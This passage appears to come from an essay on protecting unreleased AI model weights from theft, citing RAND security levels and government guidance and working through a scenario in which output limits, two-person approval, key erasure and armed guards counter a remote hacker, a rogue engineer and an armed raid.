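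A delay is an unusual security measure, but it has an advantage over guards and rate limits because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. It helps only if the company improves its defences in the meantime. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is replacing software from other companies with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. RAND similarly recommends that as little outside code as possible touch the weights at SL3. But it also warns companies that invest little in security against building their own tools, because they are more likely to add flaws than remove them. Deutscher doesn't mention any new guards, though a company could hire them without announcing it.

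Government advice has also concentrated on preventing copying. In April 2024, American and allied security agencies told organisations that run AI systems to strengthen the interfaces to their weights, isolate the storage and disable hardware connections they didn't need. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The SL5 Task Force has been working on what the highest security level would require in practice.

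RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched its "moonshot R&D" projects, planned as research into unconventional ways to reach much higher security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the top levels of protection for their know-how to start planning now for whatever takes longest, such as buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers. This seems sensible for weights too, because a developer can't build an isolated data centre in the weeks after discovering that a model is dangerous.

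### One plan for three threats

Suppose a developer has trained but not released a trillion-parameter model that could help someone kill many people. The developer keeps two encrypted copies in different cities, and 30 researchers use them through restricted interfaces. Hardware at each site limits outgoing data to 25 gigabytes a year. Nobody may take electronic devices into the machine rooms. Two people in different cities must approve any new copy, and staff at either site or at headquarters can erase the keys.

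| Threat | What stops the theft | What armed guards add |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker abroad takes over a researcher's account | The account can't read the whole file, and the output limit gives staff time to notice and cut the connection | Nothing |
| An engineer tries to leave with the weights on a drive | The engineer can't bring in a drive, connect it or approve a copy alone | Searches and detention, which rarely require a gun |
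| An armed gang tries to take the servers | Locked doors delay the gang while staff erase the keys and cut the power | More delay, and protection for the staff |

The hacker would need 20 years to take the 4-bit version from one site, or ten years using both sites at once. If a tenth of the file is enough, the hacker would need one year using both sites. The developer therefore can't rely on the limit alone, and its staff need a good chance of finding an intruder within months. Guards might still catch an accomplice sent to plant a device, but they wouldn't need guns for that.

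The engineer's best chance is to recruit the second person who must approve a copy. If one employee in a hundred would agree to help, and the developer picked the pair at random, the chance that both would agree is one in ten thousand. The real risk is higher because the engineer can choose whom to ask, but any colleague who is asked might report the request. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases.

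Armed guards could make the most difference in the raid. If staff again need two and a half minutes to make the weights unreadable, but the doors hold for only two, the gang reaches the weights 30 seconds before they become unreadable. Guards who hold the gang off for another minute would prevent that, and the ordinary rules on defending life would already let them shoot.

The plan is weakest if an insider helps the gang. An employee who disables the key erasure beforehand could give the gang all the time it needs, and the guards would then have to stop the gang from removing the servers. The developer can reduce that risk by letting headquarters erase the keys independently and by testing the system often. A stronger door could also provide the extra minute, but it wouldn't protect an employee on the same side of it as the gang.
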